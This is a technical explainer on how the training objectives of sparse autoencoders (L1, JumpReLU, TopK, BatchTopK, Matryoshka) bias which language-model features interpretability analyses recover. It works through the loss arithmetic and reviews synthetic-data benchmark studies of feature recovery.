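# How the sparsity objective biases which concepts interpretability tools report

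## What a sparse autoencoder is and what its objective rewards

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. Each part corresponds to one unit of the SAE, and only a few units are active on any given piece of text. Analysts give the units labels such as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers", and they interpret the labels of the active units as the concepts the model is using at that moment. SAEs have become a standard tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside.

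Training adjusts an SAE to lower a numerical score called the loss, without specifying which concepts the SAE should find. The loss rises when the units together reproduce the model's activity less accurately, and when more of them are active at once. A concept tends to get its own unit if having one lowers the loss, so the list of concepts an analyst sees depends on the loss as well as on the model. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs may be second-best for acting on concepts a researcher can already specify, but are powerful for discovering concepts the researcher could not have specified. The effect of the loss matters most in discovery, because the researcher has no list of expected concepts to check for omissions.

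### Features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, and these numbers are the activations. The vector has d entries; in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, d is 768. A common working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that the model stores each property it tracks as a fixed direction in this d-dimensional space. Such a direction is a feature. The activation vector x is then roughly a sum:

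x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Each f is a direction of length one, and each a is the strength of that feature on the token. Most strengths are zero on any one token.

A model's features need not match the concepts people can name, such as "written in French" or "harmful request". A model may spread one concept over many features, or use features for which people have no word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the hypothesis that features are directions in the activations a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Two findings support it: simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts from the activations, and adding a direction to the activations often changes the model's behaviour in the expected way. But researchers have also found features that need several dimensions and computations that no set of single directions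 describes well.

Analysts use SAEs because many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the d numbers can't be interpreted one by one. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that models represent far more features than they have dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones, and the overlaps do little harm as long as few features are active at the same time. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) pack 16,384 artificial features into 768 dimensions, and they estimate that the resulting crowding is about what a billion features would cause in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis, because neurons can come to respond to several things even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

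### The encoder, the decoder and the L1 loss

An SAE is meant to undo the crowding by representing each activation vector with a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. These units are called latents, and the full set is the dictionary. The number of latents, n, is the dictionary's width. It is usually several times d and can be very large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with 16 million latents trained on GPT-4's activations.

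The SAE has two halves. The encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix E and adds a vector of offsets b, which gives one number u for each latent, its pre-activation. A rule then decides which of these numbers survive. In the original design the rule is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

u = Ex + b,  z = ReLU(u)

The decoder turns the surviving numbers z back into an approximation of the original vector:

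x̂ = Dz + b′

Each column of D is one latent's direction in activation space. If training goes well, that column points along one of the model's features, and the latent's activation z estimates the feature's strength.

Accurate reconstruction alone would not produce this result. With more latents than dimensions, there are endlessly many ways to write the same vector as a sum of decoder columns, most of which use a great many latents and mean nothing to a reader. The loss therefore adds a charge for using latents. The natural quantity to charge for is the number active on each token, whose average researchers call L0. But that number stays constant under small changes to the SAE's parameters and then jumps by one, so it gives gradient descent, the usual training procedure, no slope to follow. Early SAEs charged for the summed size of the activations instead, a quantity known as the L1 norm:

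L1 loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The coefficient λ (lambda) sets the weight of the activation penalty relative to that error. Every decoder column must also have length one. Without this constraint, training could halve all the activations and double the columns, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents.

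### What one latent is worth

A simplified calculation shows which features this loss favours. Suppose a feature is present on a fraction p of tokens, always with strength a. Suppose also that its direction is perpendicular to every other feature's, so the other latents don't affect it, and that an available latent has a decoder column pointing exactly along it.

Without that latent, the SAE misses the feature wherever it occurs, and the squared error is a². With the latent active at level z, the error falls to (a − z)², and the charge is λz. The cost on such a token is

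(a − z)² + λz

Setting the derivative, −2(a − z) + λ, to zero gives z = a − λ/2. If a is smaller than λ/2 this would be negative, which the encoder does not allow, and the cheapest choice is to leave the latent off. So the best activation is max(a − λ/2, 0), a standard result which Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, also use in their proofs. Putting it back into the cost gives λa − λ²/4, which is lower than a² by exactly (a − λ/2)². Averaged over all tokens, including those where the feature is absent, the latent saves

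p(a − λ/2)² when a is greater than λ/2, and nothing otherwise.

When λ = 1, a latent for a common, strong feature (p = 0.1, a = 2) reduces the loss by 0.1 × 1.5² = 0.225. A latent for a rare feature that is twice as strong (p = 0.0001, a = 4) reduces it by 0.0001 × 3.5², or about 0.0012. A latent for a common, weak feature (p = 0.1, a = 0.4) doesn't reduce it at all, because the feature's strength is below the cut-off of 0.5. The best SAE under this loss therefore has no latent for the weak feature, even though it is present a thousand times as often as the rare one.

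Real features vary in strength from token to token, so the same reasoning applies to each occurrence separately. A feature whose strength ranges from 0.2 to 2 would get a latent, but the latent would not activate on any occurrence below 0.5, and an analyst relying on it would conclude that the feature was absent there.

### Shrinkage and the designs of 2024

The formula for the best activation also implies that when a latent fires, its activation is a − λ/2 instead of a. This effect is called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with an SAE that has a single feature of strength 1 to reproduce. At λ = 1 the SAE produces 1/2, although a perfect reconstruction is available. The loss is the same for every feature, so weak features lose the largest share of their strength. At λ = 1, a feature of strength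 4 loses an eighth of its strength, while a feature of strength 0.6 loses five-sixths. Anyone who ranks latents by how strongly they fire is therefore using numbers that understate weak features most.

Shrinkage is easy to measure in trained SAEs. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues computed the factor by which an SAE's reconstructions were too small, and found that it moved further from 1 as λ rose. Gao and colleagues froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then optimised the activation values for the best reconstruction. In the L1-trained SAEs, this tended to increase the values, as expected if the penalty had been reducing them.

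The Gated SAE, introduced in April 2024, was a direct response. An L1-trained encoder has to decide whether a feature is present and also estimate how strong it is, and only the decision needs a sparsity charge. The Gated design separates the two:

z = 1[Gx + g > 0] × ReLU(Mx + m)

The first factor is a gate that is either one or zero for each latent, and the second estimates the latent's strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the numbers that determine the gate. An extra loss term keeps the gate useful by penalizing poor reconstructions made from those numbers alone. In tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters, the new SAEs showed essentially no shrinkage and needed about half as many active latents for comparable accuracy.

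The Gated SAE paper tested whether the improvement over ordinary L1-trained SAEs came only from correcting the sizes of latent activations. The experiment froze the directions of L1-trained SAEs and trained only a rescaling and a shift for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap, so most of the improvement came from better encoder and decoder directions. The L1 penalty had affected which directions the SAE learned as well as the activation sizes, and rescaling the activations after training does not change the directions.

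JumpReLU SAEs followed in July 2024. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gave every latent its own learned threshold θ and went back to charging for the number of active latents:

z = u if u > θ, and 0 otherwise

JumpReLU loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + c × (number of active latents)

A latent's pre-activation is often slightly positive even when its feature is absent, because other features overlap with it. An ordinary ReLU lets these false activations through. Lowering the latent's offset removes them, but it also lowers every correct activation by the same amount. A JumpReLU latent instead outputs zero for anything below the threshold θ and passes everything above it unchanged. The count of active latents on any single token still gives no slope for training θ, but the average loss over many tokens changes smoothly with θ, and its slope can be estimated from the tokens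 whose pre-activations fall close to the threshold. Training raises θ as long as the reduction in the sparsity penalty outweighs the increase in reconstruction error.

In the simplified setting, a latent with this fixed penalty c reproduces the feature at full strength, removes an error of a², and incurs c each time it activates. It therefore lowers the average loss by p(a² − c). The shrinkage is gone, but there is still a cut-off, because activating the latent lowers the loss only if a is greater than √c. With c = 0.25 the cut-off is 0.5, the same as under L1 with λ = 1. The Gated SAE also has a cut-off, since its gate opens in this setting only when a exceeds λ/2. The 2024 designs corrected the reported strength of features above the cut-off but still excluded weaker ones.

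### TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka training

TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues applied to language models in June 2024, have no sparsity charge at all. The encoder keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone:

z = TopK(Ex + b),  TopK loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

When Gao and colleagues ran their optimiser on TopK SAEs, the corrections showed no upward bias, so TopK also avoids shrinkage. It is easier to tune as well, because a researcher who wants 32 active latents can set k to 32 instead of training several SAEs at different values of λ. Barez and colleagues report that k is commonly between 32 and 150.

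TopK has no sparsity penalty, so a latent reduces the squared reconstruction error by the full a² on every token where its feature is among the k strongest, and by nothing elsewhere. There is no fixed strength below which a feature is lost. If k is 32 and a token has 20 active features, all of them are kept, including one of strength 0.4. If the token has 40, the weakest eight are cut, whatever their strength. A latent may therefore detect a weak feature in text with few other features but not activate for it where k stronger ones are present.

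BatchTopK relaxes the fixed number. For a batch of m tokens, the encoder keeps the m × k largest activations in the whole batch:

z = u if u is among the m × k largest in the batch, and 0 otherwise

The loss is the same reconstruction error as before. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) reports that, with this method, some tokens had one active latent and others had more than 80. After training, a single threshold for all latents, estimated from the training batches, replaces the comparison across the batch, so a token's result does not depend on the other tokens in its batch.

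The difference between TopK and BatchTopK matters for weak features. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), a fixed limit of k latents per token is equivalent to a separate penalty on active latents for each token, while a limit for the whole batch is equivalent to one common penalty. Under TopK, the penalty is low on a token with few strong features, so a weak feature can be active there. Under BatchTopK, the same feature has to exceed a threshold set across the whole batch. BatchTopK therefore treats weak features much as JumpReLU does, which fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that the two are nearly equivalent in performance and are state of the art.

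*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced Matryoshka training, which adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries. The first latents must therefore reconstruct the activation on their own, so general concepts move to the front of the dictionary.

The plain L1 SAE is now mainly a baseline. Barez and colleagues note that Gemma Scope 2, a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses JumpReLU, and that Llama Scope, a similar collection for Meta's Llama 3.1, uses TopK. They add that comparisons against L1 partly reflect shrinkage rather than dictionary quality. Findings about bias in L1-trained SAEs may not apply to the SAEs people use today.

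### Weak features and rare features

The table gives the expected saving for the same three features under each kind of objective, with λ = 1 and c = 0.25. The TopK column assumes each feature is always among the k strongest.

| Feature | L1 | Fixed price (JumpReLU) | TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and strong (p = 0.1, a = 2) | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.4 |
| Rare and strong (p = 0.0001, a = 4) | 0.0012 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
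| Common and weak (p = 0.1, a = 0.4) | 0 | 0 | 0.016 |

Under the fixed penalty, switching on the weak feature's latent would raise the loss by 0.009 on average, so the latent stays off. Under TopK the ranking reverses, and the weak feature becomes ten times as valuable as the rare one, provided one of the k active slots is available on the tokens where it occurs.

The rare feature's value hardly depends on the objective. It is small in every column because the feature seldom occurs, and removing the sparsity penalty would raise it only to 0.0016. But it is always positive, so an SAE with enough latents and training text could lower its loss by representing this feature under any of the objectives. Extra latents make no difference for the weak feature under L1 or a fixed penalty per active latent, because representing it would add more to the penalty than it removed from the reconstruction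 error. Interpreting the evidence depends on distinguishing weak features, which the activation penalty excludes at any width, from rare features, which are missed because width and data are limited.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) analyzes how an SAE should divide N latents among features in a closely related model. Features are again perpendicular, and each has a strength of 1. Each latent then reduces the loss by p(1 − λ), which is the fixed-penalty formula above with a = 1 and λ as the penalty. The best dictionary therefore consists of the N most frequent features, and a wider dictionary adds others in decreasing order of frequency. If features differ in strength, the order depends on both p and a. Because a is squared, a feature twice as strong can be nearly four times as rare and still keep its place.

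A feature's frequency also determines how many examples a latent has to learn from. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda trained their SAEs on a billion tokens. A feature present on one token in 10,000 occurs 100,000 times in that text, while a feature present on one token in a hundred million occurs ten times, which is very little data for fitting a direction in a space of hundreds of dimensions. Widening the dictionary does not help by itself. Gao and colleagues found that, for GPT-4, the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows only as about the 0.65th power of its width. If k stays fixed and training text grows at that rate, the average latent in a dictionary ten times as wide fires less than half as many times during training. Gao and colleagues point out that the trend must break at some width, since otherwise the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero.

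Researchers call a latent dead if it has stopped firing, which Gao and colleagues defined as 10 million tokens without an activation. They found that up to 90% of latents were dead without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE with better initialisation and an extra loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error. Barez and colleagues report that latents can die because the sparsity penalty is too strong early in training, or because other latents have already captured the common patterns and left little for the rest to improve. They also report that frequent features tend to reappear when researchers retrain an SAE from a different random starting point, while rare ones vary a good deal, so a rare concept that is missing from one dictionary may be present in another.

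Widening the dictionary can even make an SAE drop a weak feature. A TopK SAE keeps only the k most active latents on each token. As the dictionary grows, more features get latents, and a weak feature that used to be in the top k may no longer be. A behaviour that a model spreads over many directions can be dropped in a similar way, because each direction is weak on its own; Ma and colleagues prove a theorem to this effect.

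### Where the simple picture fails

The calculation assumes that features are independent and perpendicular, but real features are neither. When two features often occur together, a sparsity penalty can favour a single latent for the pair. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues give the example of "red" and "triangle". If both are present with strength 2 and each active latent adds a fixed penalty c, two separate latents add 2c on that token. One latent for "red triangle", pointing halfway between the two directions, reproduces both features exactly and adds only c. An L1 penalty also favours the combined latent, which at λ = 1 reduces the loss by about 5.4, compared with 4.5 for the separate pair. The dictionary may then contain every feature in some form without showing the analyst either of the concepts the model uses. In a related problem, feature absorption, a general latent stops activating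 on cases that a more specific latent has taken over.

Limiting an SAE to a few latents per token can also distort the latents it learns. Training can tilt a latent's direction toward other features that often accompany its own, which recovers part of the error from features the limit excludes. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) finds this kind of mixing when L0 is too low, and also when it is too high, and uses the similarity between decoder directions as a warning sign. On artificial data with 11 active features per token, the similarity was lowest when the SAE's L0 was also 11. In SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small sets of latents were also best at detecting known concepts when L0 was around 200. This evidence suggests that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low. The values of k that Barez and colleagues report as typical are also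 below 200, although the right value presumably differs between models and layers.

A feature that is not a single direction can take up many latents. Michaud and colleagues trained L1 SAEs on points lying on a circle and found that the loss kept falling as the SAE divided the circle among dozens of latents, each covering a smaller arc. If real activations contain common features of this sort, those features could take up latents that would otherwise represent rarer ones. In a simulation with one such feature and unfavourable assumptions, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. It is not known whether this happens in real SAEs. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss levelled off early and the SAEs stopped subdividing the feature. Michaud and colleagues think this geometry may be more realistic.

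### Three possible causes of a biased report

When an SAE-based analysis reports frequent, strong concepts and misses others, the sparsity term is only one possible cause. It affects weak features, features that often occur together, and anything a model spreads thinly over many directions. Researchers can test for its effect by varying λ, c or k while keeping the width and the training text fixed. If the missing concept returns when the sparsity constraint is loosened, the sparsity term was responsible.

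The reconstruction term would bias which features the dictionary learns even without a sparsity penalty. Missing a feature adds squared error in proportion to p × a², where p is how often the feature is active and a is how strongly, so a dictionary of limited size favors features that are frequent, strong or both. Limited training text adds to the effect. If a rare concept is missing for these reasons, more latents, more text, or a training mix in which the concept is common should recover it, while a lower sparsity penalty should help little. The effects of the sparsity penalty are hard to separate from those of limited dictionary size and training text when a comparison changes L0 and width together, or compares architectures at different levels of sparsity.

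The last possible reason a concept is missing is how analysts choose and label latents. A dictionary may have tens of thousands of latents or millions, and people look at very few of them. They often rank latents by how differently they fire on two sets of text, then inspect those at the top. Labeling adds another bias. Peng and colleagues describe the usual method, in which analysts show a language model the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and ask what they share. The resulting label describes the latent's strongest activations and may fit its weaker ones badly. None of this involves the training objective. A latent for the missing concept may be in the dictionary and working well, in which case analysts would find it by ranking the same latents differently, without retraining.

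## Synthetic data: which known features are recovered

Telling these causes apart requires a list of the features that an SAE should find, and nobody has such a list for a language model. Researchers usually rely on indirect tests, such as whether a latent is easy to label or good at detecting a concept, but these tests are weak evidence. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that SAEs with some parts fixed at random values scored almost as well on them as fully trained SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin) found two metrics in the standard benchmark suite too unreliable to use.

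Synthetic data come with a list of the true features, which real model activations lack. The researcher picks the feature directions, decides how often and how strongly each feature is active, and adds the active ones together to make activation vectors. The researcher then trains the SAE on the vectors alone and compares its latents with the true features.

The cosine similarity between a latent's decoder column and a feature measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Researchers commonly count a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent exceeds a threshold such as 0.8. But a latent can have the right direction and still detect the feature poorly. Precision and recall measure detection. Precision is the share of the latent's activations that fall on samples containing the feature, and recall is the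 share of samples containing the feature on which the latent activates. The F1 score combines the two into one number between 0 and 1.

Synthetic data are also easier for an SAE than real activations, because every feature is guaranteed to be a single direction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore describe their benchmark as a lower bound, meaning that an SAE design that fails on it is unlikely to work on a language model. Success on the benchmark is much weaker evidence of how a design will perform on a language model.

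### A dictionary with room for every feature

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space. Features were active independently, about 20 per sample, and their strengths all came from the same distribution, with a median of 1. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, so both width and sparsity matched the data. Most earlier synthetic studies used only about two features per dimension, whereas SAEs on language models commonly have 32 or more latents per dimension.

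In one version of the experiment, every feature was active on the same fraction of samples, 0.00625. In the other, feature frequencies had a long tail, as they seem to in real models, and were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁵·⁵ (one sample in about 316,000) to 10⁻¹·² (one in 16).

| SAE | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
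| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% (3 of 3,200) | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

When feature frequencies were long-tailed, all four SAEs recovered the most frequent features but did not match the rare ones in the tail. Matryoshka training shifted recovery slightly toward moderately common features, but the SAE trained this way missed some of the most frequent ones. The SAEs had at least as many latents as there were features, so limited capacity can't explain the missing tail.

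The arithmetic of the frequency range shows how little the tail matters to the reconstruction error. The range covers 4.3 powers of ten, and each power of ten holds the same number of features. Frequencies below 0.001 take up 2.5 of the 4.3, so about 58% of the features, or 1,860 of them, are that rare. Their share of all feature activity is

(10⁻³ − 10⁻⁵·⁵) / (10⁻¹·² − 10⁻⁵·⁵) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6%. Because strengths follow the same distribution for every feature, the rare ones also account for roughly 1.6% of the variance. An SAE could ignore well over half of the features and lose less than two percentage points of explained variance.

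If the recovered features are the most frequent ones, the same arithmetic gives a rough frequency cut-off for each SAE. TopK's 43% would include features present on at least about one sample in 1,100, and together these supply nearly 99% of all activity. The 7–9% recovered by the other three SAEs would include only features present on at least about one sample in 35, which supply between 50% and 59%. Yet explained variance was 0.71 for all four, so the other three must have explained some of the variance with latents that match no true feature, or with matched latents that also help reconstruct other features.

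### Good reconstruction from wrong directions

When every feature is equally common and equally strong, the reconstruction term does not favor any of them. The BatchTopK SAE still recovered only three, while explaining about 67% of the variance.

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that an SAE with more latents than there are features can reach zero loss in a simplified version of the problem without recovering any of the features. It also shows that training can get stuck. In the paper's example, there are two perpendicular features and two latents. One latent responds to both features and reproduces the midpoint between them, and the other is dead. A separate latent for each feature would bring the loss to zero, but no small change to the encoder alone, or to the decoder alone, reduces the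 loss.

Crowding probably makes such solutions more competitive in Korznikov and colleagues' data. Two random directions in 100 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 20 other active features add random interference of about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45 to a latent's pre-activation, even if the latent points exactly along its own feature. That feature contributes about 1 when active. With 3,200 latents, around 40 whose features are absent would exceed 1 by chance on a typical sample. An SAE with the correct dictionary would therefore often select the wrong latents, and a dictionary of wrong directions can reconstruct the activations about as well.

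Tang and colleagues' own experiment was much less crowded, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature was active on 1% of samples, so interference was roughly 0.11 of a typical feature's strength. The SAEs had 16,000 latents. At a stricter threshold of 0.95, TopK recovered 84.9% of the features, BatchTopK 84.8% and Matryoshka 83.7%. BatchTopK's near-total failure in the crowded data is therefore not inherent to the method. L1 and JumpReLU SAEs recovered nothing at this threshold, with average best similarities of 0.21 and 0.24. JumpReLU's low score is probably due to how the SAE was trained, since JumpReLU does about as well as BatchTopK in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests.

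### L1 and TopK at similar sparsity

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) compared the L1 and TopK objectives on a much smaller problem. A small network learned to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions, with some features counting more than others in training. The network dropped the ten least important features, leaving 22 for the SAEs to recover. Each SAE had 128 latents, and Bal trained three with each setting. The threshold for recovering a feature was a cosine similarity of 0.9.

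| Objective | L0 | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1, λ = 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 0.77 |
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |
| L1, λ = 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 0.27 |
| TopK, k = 9 | 9.0 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| L1, λ = 0.01 | 10.7 | 0.0033 | 0.23 |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |

TopK reconstructs better throughout, but it recovers clearly more features only at an L0 of about 4. Above that, both objectives recover features poorly, and the run with the most accurate reconstruction in the table has the worst recovery. Only about one of the 22 features is active on an average sample, so an L0 of 13 allows far more active latents than necessary.

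The decline at high L0 may be less secure than it appears in the table. When Bal retrained two of the TopK SAEs with fully deterministic settings, the k = 4 SAE again recovered all 22 features, but the k = 13 SAE recovered 18, up from an average of two or three in the first runs. The experiment also can't show a preference for common features, because every feature was active equally often.

In a repeat of Gao and colleagues' shrinkage test, re-optimising the activation values raised them by 22.5% on average for the L1 SAE and left them unchanged for the TopK SAE.

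### A larger benchmark with fewer latents than features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's SynthSAEBench is closer to a language model in several respects. Its 16,384 features are correlated, and two-thirds of them belong to a hierarchy in which a specific feature can be active only when a more general one is. Sibling features are never active together, just as one animal can't be both a dog and a bird. About 34 features are active per sample, with average strengths between 4 and 5.

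The recommended SAE has only 4,096 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this width because they expect any SAE on a language model to have fewer latents than the model has features. Mixing several features in one latent then lowers the squared error, and they regard this as part of the problem an SAE design should solve. At this width, at least three-quarters of the features have no latent of their own. These features do not lower the F1 score, because it is an average over latents, each scored against the feature it matches best.

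SynthSAEBench also has no very rare features. Its feature frequencies range from 0.4 to 0.0005, and training uses 200 million samples, so even the rarest feature occurs about 100,000 times. About half of the features in Korznikov and colleagues' long-tailed data are rarer than SynthSAEBench's rarest feature. The benchmark is therefore more informative about how well latents detect fairly common features than about how well they detect very rare ones.

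Matryoshka SAEs had the best detection F1 score of any design, about 0.88. Supervised linear probes trained on the same activations reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The comparison favored the probes, which had labels and a separately tuned threshold for each feature, but their score shows that the activations contained enough information for a linear classifier to detect these features.

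Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the SAEs' L0 from 15 to 45 and found that raising it increased recall and reduced precision. At low L0, latents don't fire on many samples that contain their feature. They fire on more of these samples at high L0, but also on samples without the feature, because other features overlap with their direction. So an analyst who takes an inactive latent as proof that a concept is absent will be wrong more often with a sparser SAE.

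Another experiment varied how much each feature's strength changes from sample to sample. As the standard deviation rose from 0.5 to 10, F1 fell for every SAE, although the latents' directions became more accurate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that occasional very strong activations make a direction easier to learn, while weak ones become hard to distinguish from the overlap of other features. The simple calculation predicts this bias against weak occurrences, which here affects features that do have a latent.

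Part of the fall may come from the scoring. At the largest spread, about a third of the strengths drawn would be negative, and the data generator sets those to zero. The benchmark still counts the feature as present on those samples, although there is nothing to detect. At high spread, plain L1 SAEs unexpectedly learned the most accurate directions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not know why. Although this older objective gives worse reconstruction, it evidently does not always give worse directions.

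The Matching Pursuit SAE picks its latents one at a time, choosing each to reduce the error left by those before it. It reconstructed the SynthSAEBench data best but scored poorly on recovering the true features' directions and on detecting when those features were active. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso crowded the features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance went up while its recovery of true features went down. It was using accidental overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction.

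### Why the rankings disagree

In Korznikov and colleagues' study, TopK recovers the most and Matryoshka is among the designs that recover the least. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's study, Matryoshka ranks first, with BatchTopK and JumpReLU close together behind it. That study did not include plain TopK, so the conflict between the two studies is over Matryoshka.

The results differ partly because the data differ. Matryoshka training favours general concepts, which helps when the features form a hierarchy. SynthSAEBench's features do, while Korznikov and colleagues' features are independent and none is more general than another. SynthSAEBench is also less crowded. By the same rough calculation, its interference is about 0.21 of a typical feature's strength, compared with 0.45 in Korznikov and colleagues' data.

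But Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and their ranking hardly changed. At an L0 of 20, the average similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. Differences in data therefore cannot fully explain why the two studies disagree, and the remaining candidates are scoring and training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's direction score pairs each latent with a different feature, while Korznikov and colleagues' score lets several features share a latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also adjusted JumpReLU's starting threshold for synthetic data and gave Matryoshka SAEs an extra loss term designed to revive dead latents at each level of the dictionary. Each study's ranking of objectives therefore partly reflects how the SAEs were trained.

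Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's lead an artefact of the simplified data because, on Gemma-2-2B, TopK SAEs with parts fixed at random values did nearly as well as trained ones on the usual tests. This inference is weak, since they mainly argue that these tests cannot show whether an SAE has recovered the true features. It is unclear whether TopK's lead carries over to language models.

### Features that cancel each other

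In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe how an SAE can lose weak features even without a sparsity penalty. They analyse an SAE trained only to minimise reconstruction error, using features that share dimensions in a regular pattern, such as pairs pointing in opposite directions. They prove that, for these patterns, one of the best possible SAEs has latents pointing exactly along the true features. However, even that SAE can give the wrong strengths for those features.

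In the first example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The first has a dimension to itself, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension, so the activation vector is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8), or (0.5, 0.2). The SAE assigns the features strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, but the strongest feature appears weaker than the first, and the third is missing. In another example, three features lie at equal angles in a plane, with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the SAE assigns them 0.3, 0 and 0.

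Whenever two opposed features are active together, the stronger one shrinks by the strength of the weaker, and the weaker one disappears. A feature's frequency matters only because it affects how often the two are active together. Cui and colleagues prove that recovery is exact if features are so sparse that two are almost never active together. Changing the SAE's L0 or width would not help in the first example, because the same activation vector could have come from strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.

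Bal found a related problem in trained SAEs. The SAE with k = 4 recovered all 22 features by direction, but for two of them, the matching latent (similarity above 0.999) never activated when the feature was present. The small network had stored each of these two features in the direction opposite another feature. The SAE had learned a single latent for each opposed pair, and because activations cannot be negative, the latent responded to only one feature in the pair. The usual direction score ignores sign, so it counts both features as recovered.

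Cui and colleagues propose weighting the reconstruction error to give less weight to dimensions that many features share. In practice, it is unknown how many features share each dimension, so they use variance as a proxy and give high-variance dimensions more weight. On synthetic data with many features active at once, this reduced the error in the recovered feature strengths. On Pythia-160M, a small language model, it raised an automated interpretability score at all 12 layers, by 3.8 percentage points on average. The score measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activations from its label, so it does not show whether the method recovered missing features. Weighting by variance also seems unlikely to help rare features, which contribute little variance.

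### Is the reconstruction term responsible?

Korznikov and colleagues attribute the missing tail to the reconstruction objective, which they say biases SAEs toward the most frequent features. Their data support this in one important respect, because the rare features are as strong as the common ones. A sparsity penalty excludes weak features, so it would remove the same share of occurrences from both groups. TopK and BatchTopK, which have no such penalty, also lost the tail. Tang and colleagues' theory supports the same explanation, since it gives each very sparse feature roughly the same p × a² weight as the simple calculation.

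That explanation fits the comparison between TopK and BatchTopK less well. Both minimised the same reconstruction error, with the same width, data and average number of active latents. They differed only in whether the limit of 20 applied to each sample or to the batch average. This was enough to change recovery from 7–9% to 43%, and the estimated frequency cut-off from about one sample in 35 to one in 1,100. The reconstruction term can explain why SAEs recover common features first, but how many of the rarer ones they recover depends heavily on how they enforce sparsity, at least in data this crowded.

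Loosening the sparsity constraint also helped. When Korznikov and colleagues raised L0 from 20 to 100 on SynthSAEBench, average similarity rose from 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK and from 0.32 to 0.49 for BatchTopK, with smaller gains for JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Some improvement is unsurprising, because an L0 of 20 is below the 34 features active on an average sample. The averages do not show whether rare features gained more than common ones.

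With enough latents, the reconstruction objective alone does not favour leaving out rare features, because a latent for a rare feature still lowers the error a little. But training may never find that improvement, since a feature with a frequency of 10⁻⁵·⁵ appears only about three times in a million samples. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) provides some evidence that training is part of the problem. It tested SAEs with a full 16,384 latents on SynthSAEBench. Reviving inactive latents, lowering the learning rate over time and retuning the sparsity level substantially improved recovery for standard designs, including recovery of the rarest features. A new method called BeFOND did better still at every frequency. These recipes also changed sparsity, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training.

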